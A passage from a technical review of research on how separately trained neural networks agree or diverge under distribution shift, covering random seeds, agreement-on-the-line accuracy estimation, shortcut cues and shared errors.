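Lower accuracy explains part of the rise in disagreement. Two models that are each right on 75.9% of inputs can disagree on at most 48.2%, but two that are each right on 25.9% could disagree on all of them. For the ResNet copies, disagreement was 0.66 times the error rate on ImageNet and 0.69 times on ObjectNet. For the BiT copies, the ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.53, so in both cases disagreement grew only a little faster than error. Baek and colleagues later used agreement between models to predict the models' accuracy under some shifts. Still, the copies could have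 made the same new errors, and many of their errors differed.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They fine-tuned ten copies and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. The new set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), but its size was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies estimated the probability of disease about equally reliably for all four familiar cameras, but their estimates for the new camera went wrong in different ways. The evidence was weaker for a system that classifies skin conditions. Of the four skin types tested, only one showed more variation between copies than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03).

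Simple models can also diverge on new inputs. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many of these variants usually occur together, so a model can use any one of them as a substitute for its neighbours. The models performed similarly on British participants, the group they were trained on, but their performance varied much more on participants of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model for the British group would have helped little in finding a good one for the other.

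D'Amour and colleagues derive the effect mathematically for a simple network whose hidden layer has random, untrained features. As the network and its dataset grow, versions with different random features approach the same error on familiar inputs. But for any one such network, there is a small change to the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects a network with other random features. They chose the change to harm a particular network, so the result shows that equally accurate models can have different weaknesses, not that an ordinary shift in the inputs will reveal them.

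### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports the most striking divergence. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

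On held-out sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset that supplied the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 copies were right on about two thirds of the pairs and wrong on another 5%.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes, it follows" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. That rule usually gives the right answer in MNLI, but it fails when the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Guessing would have given 50%, so even the best copy had learned the distinction only partly. Because HANS has just two possible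 answers and the worst copy got every one of these pairs wrong, it agreed with the best copy only on the 33.8% that the best copy also got wrong.

The copies still agreed on most of HANS. McCoy and colleagues divided the pairs into six broad categories, and performance was reasonably consistent across copies in five of them. In the three categories where the shortcuts give the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%. The copies also agreed on some pairs where the shortcut fails, because they made the same mistake. Given that the senators were helped by the managers, nearly all of them inferred that the senators had helped the managers, and no copy got more than 4% of such passive sentences right.

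McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a task that involved deciding whom a pronoun referred to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. A stress test measured how closely their choices followed the share of women in each profession, a cue they didn't need to resolve the pronoun. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, and a model's accuracy barely predicted it. The pretraining seed also had a systematic effect on the correlation.

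McCoy and colleagues propose that models diverge on new inputs because the training error has many minima of about equal depth, and small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. They suggest using models with stronger inductive biases, or training data that cover more grammatical constructions. They also point out that children who hear very different sentences still arrive at much the same grammar, so a learner with the right biases can generalise consistently from limited data.

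### How much of the variation is noise

A test set is a finite sample, and two equally good models will score differently on it by luck. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of the copies that scored highest on one half beat the average copy on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck.

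Jordan also derived a way to estimate how much the copies' scores would vary on an unlimited supply of test images. The method assumes that each copy's errors on different images are independent, like flips of separate weighted coins. Even equally good copies would then score differently on a finite test set. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation expected from this effect alone is 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Because variances add, the standard deviation from real differences between copies is about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points.

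For familiar data, then, choosing a lucky seed is nearly pointless. Jordan repeated the analysis with 1,000 copies of a network trained on ImageNet and obtained a different result for shifted test sets:

| Test images | Genuine standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 points |
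| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The genuine spread was five to eight times larger on the three shifted sets than on ImageNet. Jordan's objection therefore applies to differences on familiar data, but the larger spread supports the claim that models trained with different seeds differ more under shift. D'Amour and colleagues had found signs of the same pattern in an experiment where random errors could account for the variation in scores on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet.

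The genuine differences are still modest. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, it takes about 50 training runs to find two that differ by more than one point on sketches. Jordan also found no seeds that were good at everything. A copy's accuracy on one set was usually almost unrelated to its accuracy on another. The clearest exception was the pair ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketches. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the output. It found that seeds with unusually high robustness kept that advantage on a second test set of handwritten digits, but not on a second set of images of frost on Mars.

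Equally good models can also give different answers. In Jordan's experiments, two networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a long time disagreed on about 5.2% of the test images, though neither was really better. When both networks had the same seed and one starting weight was changed by 0.1%, they still disagreed on 5.14%. Training is so sensitive to its starting conditions that almost any small difference in them produces a different near-optimal network.

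*WILDS* (2020) gives another reason for caution about the early experiments. It is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras and tissue scans from new hospitals. The researchers trained at least three copies of a model for each dataset. In eight of the ten, the copies' scores varied by similar amounts on familiar and shifted data. For example, the standard deviation was 1.4 points on familiar wildlife cameras and 1.3 on new ones, and 5.2 points on tissue scans from familiar hospitals and 6.4 on those from new ones. The clear exceptions were online comments, where the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 3.6 points, and product reviews, where it rose from 0.1 to 0.8. For both, the shifted score measures performance on the groups or users the model serves worst, and scores for small groups fluctuate more.

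The WILDS datasets may be less ambiguous than the data in the early experiments. Their training examples come from several sources, including over 200 wildlife cameras, so a rule that works only for one camera's background helps little. The researchers also tuned the models on a separate set of shifted data. HANS, by contrast, consists of cases chosen because a likely shortcut fails on them. Distribution shift therefore doesn't always cause large differences between seeds, which are most likely when the training data fit more than one rule. But WILDS compares scores rather than individual answers, and the ObjectNet experiment shows how much models with similar scores can disagree.

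### Seeds in language models

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares seeds in Pythia, a family of open generative models, using five seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. It reports the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between seeds on ordinary text at many points during training.

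The models' similarity rose, fell and then rose again during training. At first, every model gave nearly the same probability to every token, so their predictions were similar. Between steps 16 and 256, they learned how common each token is and became more alike. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they began to use context and their predictions diverged sharply, even though each model was getting better at predicting the text. After that they slowly became more similar again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started.

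By the end of training, models with different seeds gave similar probabilities when the next token was a frequent word or a grammatical one such as "the" or "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart than before training. Some of this divergence is harmless, because a sentence may allow several nouns but only one article, and untrained models agree only because they have learned nothing. But agreement on grammatical words is weak evidence that models share concepts. Rare tokens still count as familiar inputs, but they can be common in text on a specialised subject, where average divergence could be much higher.

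Models with similar benchmark scores can still answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 Pythia training runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Accuracy varied little across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where training became unstable. The internal representations of linguistic information also stayed similar. But on two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds on individual answers settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5. This measure works like error consistency but compares the answers themselves. If four options were equally popular, a κ of 0.5 would mean that two models chose the same one 62.5% of the time.

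Better models agree more often on familiar questions, but they still disagree on some. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two copies gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. When judging whether film reviews were positive, they differed on about 2%.

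For some abilities, the random seed determines whether a model acquires them at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that seeds can split into two clusters, one that performs well and one that fails, in tests of extending a task to longer inputs or applying a grammatical rule to new sentences. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten seeds of each Pythia model and traced such abilities to particular attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on. An ability appears abruptly when a run learns the pattern it requires. Larger models are more likely to learn these patterns, so seeds that disagree at one size may agree at a larger one.

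A training run can also fail to stabilize on one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained models on data that fit both a grammatical rule based on word order and one based on sentence structure. Accuracy on familiar sentences was stable during training and consistent across seeds. On novel sentences, some runs came to follow one of the rules consistently, while the accuracy of others kept rising and falling. Stopping one of these unstable runs at a different point could produce a model that gives different answers on novel sentences.

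Seed effects are sometimes small. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and 90% of gaps were below 0.16. The gaps tended to be larger for phenomena the models had not learned well. This again compares accuracies, not individual answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for reasoning, found that retraining the same model changed its results about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest.

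The clearest recent evidence on how such models perform on new kinds of data comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model with two billion weights on 460 hours of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The six runs used different random seeds but the same starting weights, so they differed mainly in the order of the training data. On held-out audiobook recordings, their word error rates varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many volunteers, they varied by 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

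Harder recordings would produce more variation even without a shift, so Ginjala and colleagues also tested difficult audiobook recordings. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Most of the increase therefore comes from the shift, though difficulty explains part of it. With three seeds of a model four times as large, the range was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

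Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied fairness, meaning how far error rates differ between groups of speakers. They compared the effect of the seed with the effect of how strongly the model compresses the audio, which is a deliberate design choice. After training on 460 hours of clean recordings, the seed had the larger effect on 23 of 30 fairness measurements. After training on 960 hours that included more varied recordings, it had the larger effect on only 6. Quantity alone does not seem to explain this drop, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the spread between seeds. The experiment meant to separate variety from quantity was too small to settle the matter, but the result fits the WILDS findings. Varied training data can eliminate some of the rules that would otherwise fit equally well.

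## Shifts under which agreement can be predicted

Under many distribution shifts, researchers can calculate how much the agreement between two models falls, without any new labels. This is the strongest evidence that agreement on familiar inputs carries over to other inputs. It builds on an earlier finding that, on familiar data, the rate at which two models agree is often close to their accuracy.

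### Agreement as an estimate of accuracy

In practice, two equally accurate classifiers often agree at a rate close to their accuracy, though equal accuracy alone does not determine how often they agree. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers of the same design on separate samples of the same data. Their agreement was close to their accuracy, so a pair with 50% accuracy would agree on roughly half the inputs. This held approximately for neural networks, for older kernel methods, and for decision trees on 92 small tasks.

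Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate was close to the test error even for networks trained on identical data, which one would expect to disagree much less. Networks trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in different orders misclassified 33.5% of the test images and disagreed on 30.2%. Networks with different training images and different starting weights misclassified 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

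Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Suppose many copies of a network are trained to tell cats from dogs, and the share of copies that answer "cat" is treated as the ensemble's confidence. The ensemble is calibrated if, among the images that 80% of the copies call cats, 80% really are cats. Two randomly chosen copies disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A random copy is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs among these images, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The same calculation works for any share of votes, so average disagreement equals average error over the whole distribution. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between the two is at most the calibration error, which Jiang and colleagues define exactly.

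The equality between disagreement and error holds only on average, and not for every network. Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement is higher than error on many individual images and lower on many others. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained on ImageNet shared so many mistakes that they disagreed only 0.66 times as often as they were wrong, which means their votes cannot have been calibrated.

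The theorem also applies to novel inputs, provided that the ensemble is calibrated on them. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

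However, a developer cannot check the calibration without labels from the new distribution. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) makes this point and adds that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Calibration can also fail when there is no disagreement. For example, copies of classifier B would agree perfectly on images of cows on sand, which would suggest an accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy is zero.

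### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Agreement can still be informative when it does not equal accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy on familiar and new data for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data, and for many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The models usually did worse on the new data, but how much worse could be predicted from their accuracy on familiar data. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of familiar data it learned from moved it along the same line.

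The lines are straightest on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve's area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches differences near 0 and 100%, where percentages have little room to change.

Baek and colleagues made the same plot for agreement, with a point for each pair of neural networks. They studied more than 20 shifts and reported eight in detail. Three of these used new test sets that imitate CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and two added artificial fog or snow to CIFAR-10. The other three came from WILDS: satellite images from later years (fMoW), wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam) and tissue scans from a new hospital (Camelyon17). They used 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for each of the other seven shifts.

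Baek and colleagues call this pattern agreement-on-the-line. The agreements formed a clear line when, and only when, the accuracies did, and the two lines then had nearly the same slope and intercept. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. The last column shows the new agreement that each agreement line predicts for two models that agree on 84% of familiar inputs.

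| Shift | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, agreement | Intercept, agreement | Predicted new agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 76% |
| fMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 74% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 73% |
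| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.766 | −0.266 | 69% |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.411 | −0.094 | no reliable line |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.381 | 0.075 | no reliable line |

The probit of 84% is 0.994. For ImageNetV2, the line maps this to 0.972 × 0.994 − 0.274 = 0.692, and Φ(0.692) is about 76%.

Agreement can be predictable and still fall under a shift. Here disagreement rises by half, from 16% to 24%. In the table, 84% agreement on familiar inputs falls to between 69% and 80%, depending on the shift. Predicting agreement under a particular shift therefore requires the slope and intercept for that shift as well as the agreement on familiar inputs.

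### Finding the line without labels

Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution are enough to estimate the slope and intercept. A developer runs a collection of models on familiar and new inputs, counts how often each pair agrees on each set, and plots the results on the probit scale. If the points form a line, the accuracies probably do too, and the developer can use the agreement line to estimate a model's accuracy on the new inputs from its known accuracy on the familiar ones. If the points are scattered, the developer knows not to trust the estimate.

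Based on the ImageNetV2 agreement line, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar images should score about 76% on the new photographs. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 74%. This gap is typical, since the method's average error on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 percentage points. Using agreement on the new photographs as the accuracy estimate gave an average error of 6.7 points.

Baek and colleagues also developed a version that uses each pair's agreement on the new data directly. On familiar data, a pair's average accuracy differs from its agreement by some amount on the probit scale. They assume that the difference on the new data is that amount multiplied by the slope. Each pair then gives one equation in two unknown accuracies, and three models are enough to solve for all of them. This version had an average error of 1.3 points on the satellite images, but about 5 points on iWildCam and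 5.5 on Camelyon17, where the developer would have seen from the scattered agreements that the estimates might be unreliable. The models can also be snapshots of one network at different stages of its training, which gave an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1.

According to *Predicting is not Understanding*, a developer needs a further assumption before choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar inputs. A linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and novel inputs is one such assumption. The agreement plot gives only a partial test of it, because the inference from a line in the agreements to a line in the accuracies rests on an observed regularity. Baek and colleagues had to use labelled benchmarks to establish that regularity, and they do not claim that it is universal.

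The regularity also seems to be specific to neural networks. When fog is added to CIFAR-10, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other methods lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement lines have different slopes. A linear relationship in accuracy therefore does not guarantee a matching one in agreement. Something about how neural networks learn makes the two match, but Baek and colleagues do not establish what.

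### Why seeds can diverge around a good line

A very high R² is compatible with divergence between seeds because the lines are fitted across models of widely different quality, whereas underspecification concerns the scatter among models of equal quality. Suppose a collection's accuracies on new data have a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual models typically miss the line by 1 point. Then R² is 1 − 1²/10² = 0.99, but models with the same accuracy on familiar data still have the 1-point scatter, and the line explains none of it.

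The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate on familiar sentences, but their accuracy varied widely on pairs with subject and object exchanged. They would form a tall, narrow strip on a plot like Miller and colleagues'. A line fitted to many weaker and stronger models might pass through the middle of the strip, but it could not be used to tell the best copy from the worst.

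On Camelyon17, the scatter is so large that no line is visible. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on scans from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on scans from the new one. Two models at opposite ends of that range must agree on at least 90% of the familiar scans but can agree on at most 55% of the new ones. The range remained wide when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone do not explain it. Altering the training images more heavily reduced the variation but did not remove it.

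### When a line appears

Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which a line must appear. Inputs from each of two classes form a round cloud in d dimensions. The clouds are centred at μ and −μ, and both have spread σ. A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum of an input's coordinates. If θ is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/σ.

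A shift now multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. The probit of the new accuracy is

(α/γ) × (probit of the familiar accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second measures how closely the random movement lines up with the classifier's weights. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or about 0.003 with 100,000 dimensions. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on familiar inputs (a probit of 2) therefore scores about Φ(1.4) = 92% after the shift, whatever its weights are.

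The result depends on the shift being unrelated to how the models differ. Moving cows from grass to sand violates this condition because it changes the cue on which classifiers A and B differ, so A stays perfect while B fails completely. Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship can also fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, or if earlier training data contained information about the shift.

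A change in the shape of the data distribution can also break the linear trend. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but ordinary random noise changes each pixel independently. R² was only 0.44 with such noise, but 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs. Baek and colleagues repeated the experiment for agreement and again found a stronger trend with the matched noise.

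The model is much simpler than the data it is meant to explain. It covers two classes and linear classifiers, and it predicts an intercept of about zero, whereas all six reliable agreement lines in the table have negative intercepts. It also concerns only accuracy. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) analyses disagreement in networks whose hidden features are random. There, whether a line appears depends on the kind of disagreement, the size of the network relative to its data, and how strongly training penalises large weights. Even when a line appears, its intercept can differ from the error line's, which would bias an estimate of accuracy.

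Pretraining complicates the pattern because a pretrained model has seen data from outside the familiar distribution. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife photographs. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that large models fine-tuned from different base language models lay on a single accuracy line for question answering, and that the agreement line closely matched it. The paper suggests that the base models' pretraining data may have been fairly similar. If so, the shared line is weaker evidence about models that learned from very different data.

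For image models, the same paper reports average errors as a percentage of the true value. The error was 2% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 17% when agreement itself served as the estimate. The error on artificially degraded ImageNet photographs was about 15%, even after the researchers excluded the kinds of degradation for which agreements were poorly correlated.

### Opposite trends inside an average

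A strong linear trend across a whole test set can hide a large subset where the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets with OODSelect, an algorithm that picks a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher accuracy on familiar inputs do as badly as possible relative to the others.

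The most striking result came from 1,800 models that judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The models had learned from four collections of X-rays, and a fifth supplied the new images. Over all 71,433 new images, the correlation between familiar and new accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the images, it was −0.60. An invented example with 100 images shows how both can be true:

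| Correct answers | 77 images in the subset | 23 other images | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with lower familiar accuracy | 62 | 5 | 67 |
| Model with higher familiar accuracy | 58 | 20 | 78 |

The second model is worse on most of the set, but it does so much better on the other 23 images that it is better overall.

These subsets varied greatly in size. For wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall, but Salaudeen and colleagues found 1,000 images (16%) on which it was −0.77. This subset included partly hidden animals and infrared images, while the remaining photographs tended to resemble the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. For PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

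An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models that had not been used in the selection. For X-rays, the correlation remained negative, though its strength changed, even when these models had different kinds of architecture from those used in the selection. The correlation was still positive on randomly chosen subsets and close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. In an early version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues described the positive correlation as "often" an artefact of pooling different images. In the published abstract, they wrote only that it "can be" one, which better fits the variation between datasets.

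Salaudeen and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement, but shortcuts can also make the two diverge. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when the data contained no misleading cue. When the data contained one, the points formed curves instead of lines, and the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so an estimate of accuracy based on agreement would be too high. Models that use the same cue would be expected to show this pattern because they make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a varied collection of networks that all classified animals by the background could agree just as often after the animals changed places, producing a perfect agreement line while their accuracy collapsed.

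Errors in the training labels can reverse the trend for a whole test set. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits with a misleading cue. Models that were more accurate on familiar inputs were also more accurate on new ones when few labels were wrong, but less accurate on new ones when many were. The reversal occurred only when models had fitted the wrong labels exactly, and not when training stopped early.

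### Shifts that keep the same labels

The tested shifts cover new photographs of familiar objects, other artistic styles, fog, snow and noise, new cameras and hospitals, later satellite images, and questions about other kinds of text. None involves a change of ontology, and in each classification test the possible labels stay the same. For example, models trained to classify tissue scans as containing a tumour or not use the same two labels for scans from a new hospital.

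In an ontological crisis, two agents have no outputs to compare until each has chosen a map φ back to its old ontology. Researchers could count how often agents choose the same map, but none of these experiments did so. There is also no evidence that agreement on maps would follow a line fitted to agreement on image labels. The method also needs a sample of new inputs, which a developer cannot collect from a situation that has not yet occurred.

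## Why models extrapolate alike, and why they err alike

Training data are often consistent with more than one way of handling novel inputs. Separately trained models still tend to handle these inputs similarly, mainly because they share training data, an architecture or a tendency to learn simple features. These shared causes can lead models to agree on wrong answers as well as right ones.

Suppose two companies train networks to tell cows from camels. If both collect photographs from the same websites, their datasets will have the same gaps, such as a shortage of cows on sand. If both use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, both networks may learn texture more easily than overall shape. Both may also rely on the background, because separating green grass from beige sand takes far fewer weights than recognising a cow from any angle. These causes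 usually operate together, so it is hard to tell which produced a particular agreement.

### Which cue a network learns

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which cues networks use when several predict the label equally well. They adapted the design from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly people switch between sorting rules. The training images showed simple shapes on a black background, with colour, scale, shape and orientation always changing together, so any one of them was enough for perfect accuracy. For example, class 1 might contain only small red triangles at one angle, and class 2 only medium-sized green squares at another.

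In the test images, different cues could imply different classes. A medium-sized red triangle, for example, belongs to class 1 by colour and class 2 by scale, so a network's answer shows which cue it followed. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues calculated how often a network gave the label the cue implied, across all combinations of cues. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because each of those cues implies the same class as colour a third of the time.

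They trained three kinds of network ten times each: a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer used almost nothing else, while ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks used scale instead.

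To explain this order, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network has to be to learn each cue. They trained ResNet20s of different widths to label images by a single cue and recorded the smallest one whose training error fell below 1%:

| Cue, in order of preference | Weights needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

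The theory behind this explanation concerns networks with random weights. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest description of a function f. The probability that random weights produce f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. The limit halves whenever the description grows by 1/a bits, so a complex rule can occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible weights. Training is therefore more likely to end at a simple rule if one fits the data.

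This argument has gaps, because the formula gives only an upper limit and training does not choose weights at random. Scimeca and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment in which they took networks that relied on a particular cue, changed their weights by varying amounts, and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that started near a colour rule returned to colour even after large changes, while those that started near another rule drifted towards colour as the changes grew. The number of weights is also only a rough substitute for the length of a description, and the table shows what is simple for a ResNet20, which may not be simple for other learners.

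On photographs of faces, networks of all three kinds relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and then on age, though less exclusively than they had relied on colour. Training any one of the network designs from ten seeds would not have revealed this as a problem, because the runs agreed. If ethnicity and age predicted a label equally well in the training data, separate companies could train models that rely on ethnicity and make the same mistakes about the same people.

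Later work supports the general pattern. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easy features instead of the features that make up the object when the easy ones are enough for correct classification. The paper also discusses "unlearnable examples", which are training images with easily learned noise deliberately added. Models trained on these images perform terribly on ordinary test images, which suggests they learned the noise.

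The 100 copies of BERT that differed so much on sentences with subject and object swapped seem to contradict this consistency. D'Amour and colleagues concluded from their own language experiments that an architecture does not force a model to use a particular shortcut. The findings are compatible if agreement depends on how much the candidate rules differ in complexity. Colour is so much simpler than orientation that models learn it whatever the seed, whereas chance may decide between two grammatical rules of similar complexity. No one has tested this explanation across both kinds of task, but it fits the BERT copies' results on passive sentences, where nearly all made the same mistake.

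### A lower bound on shared errors

Published accuracy and agreement figures are enough to show that models share errors, even if nobody has released their individual answers. Two models agree when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer, so

agreement = share on which both are right + share on which both give the same wrong answer

Both models cannot be right more often than the less accurate one is. It follows that

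share with the same wrong answer ≥ agreement − accuracy of the less accurate model

For many copies with similar accuracy, the average agreement minus the average accuracy gives a lower bound for the average pair. The disagreement rates that D'Amour and colleagues reported for ImageNet and for the unusual photographs in ObjectNet lead to these figures:

| | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | BiT, ImageNet | BiT, ObjectNet |
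|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 84.0% | 49.1% | 93.6% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 25.9% | 86.2% | 52.0% |
| Same wrong answer, at least | 8.1% | 23.2% | 7.4% | 22.7% |
| As a share of all agreements | 10% | 47% | 8% | 30% |
| As a share of one copy's errors | 34% | 31% | 54% | 47% |

Two ResNet-50 copies therefore give the same wrong answer on at least 23% of ObjectNet images. Chance cannot explain this, because wrong answers picked at random from the other 112 classes would match on fewer than 1% of the images.

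When two of these copies agree on an ImageNet photograph, they may be right up to 90% of the time, compared with at most 53% for an ObjectNet photograph. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer on the novel photographs. Part of the difference may come from the choice of classes, since the ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 classes.

The last row of the table shows that, at least by this lower bound, a typical error was no more likely to be shared on ObjectNet. The copies made many more errors there, and about the same fraction of them coincided. So novelty can make agreement less trustworthy even when the models' mistakes are no more alike.

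The true share of identical errors is higher than the bound whenever the copies are right on different images. If two ResNet-50 copies were both right on only 20% of ObjectNet, they would have to share a wrong answer on 29.1%. A bound of zero also doesn't prove that models err independently. Two models with 60% accuracy could both be right on 40% of inputs and give the same wrong answer on 20%. Their agreement would then be 60%, equal to their accuracy, so the bound would be zero despite their shared errors.

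### Falling back on a constant answer

Models can also agree because their outputs have largely stopped depending on the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often approach the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would give the lowest average error on the training data if it were used for every input.

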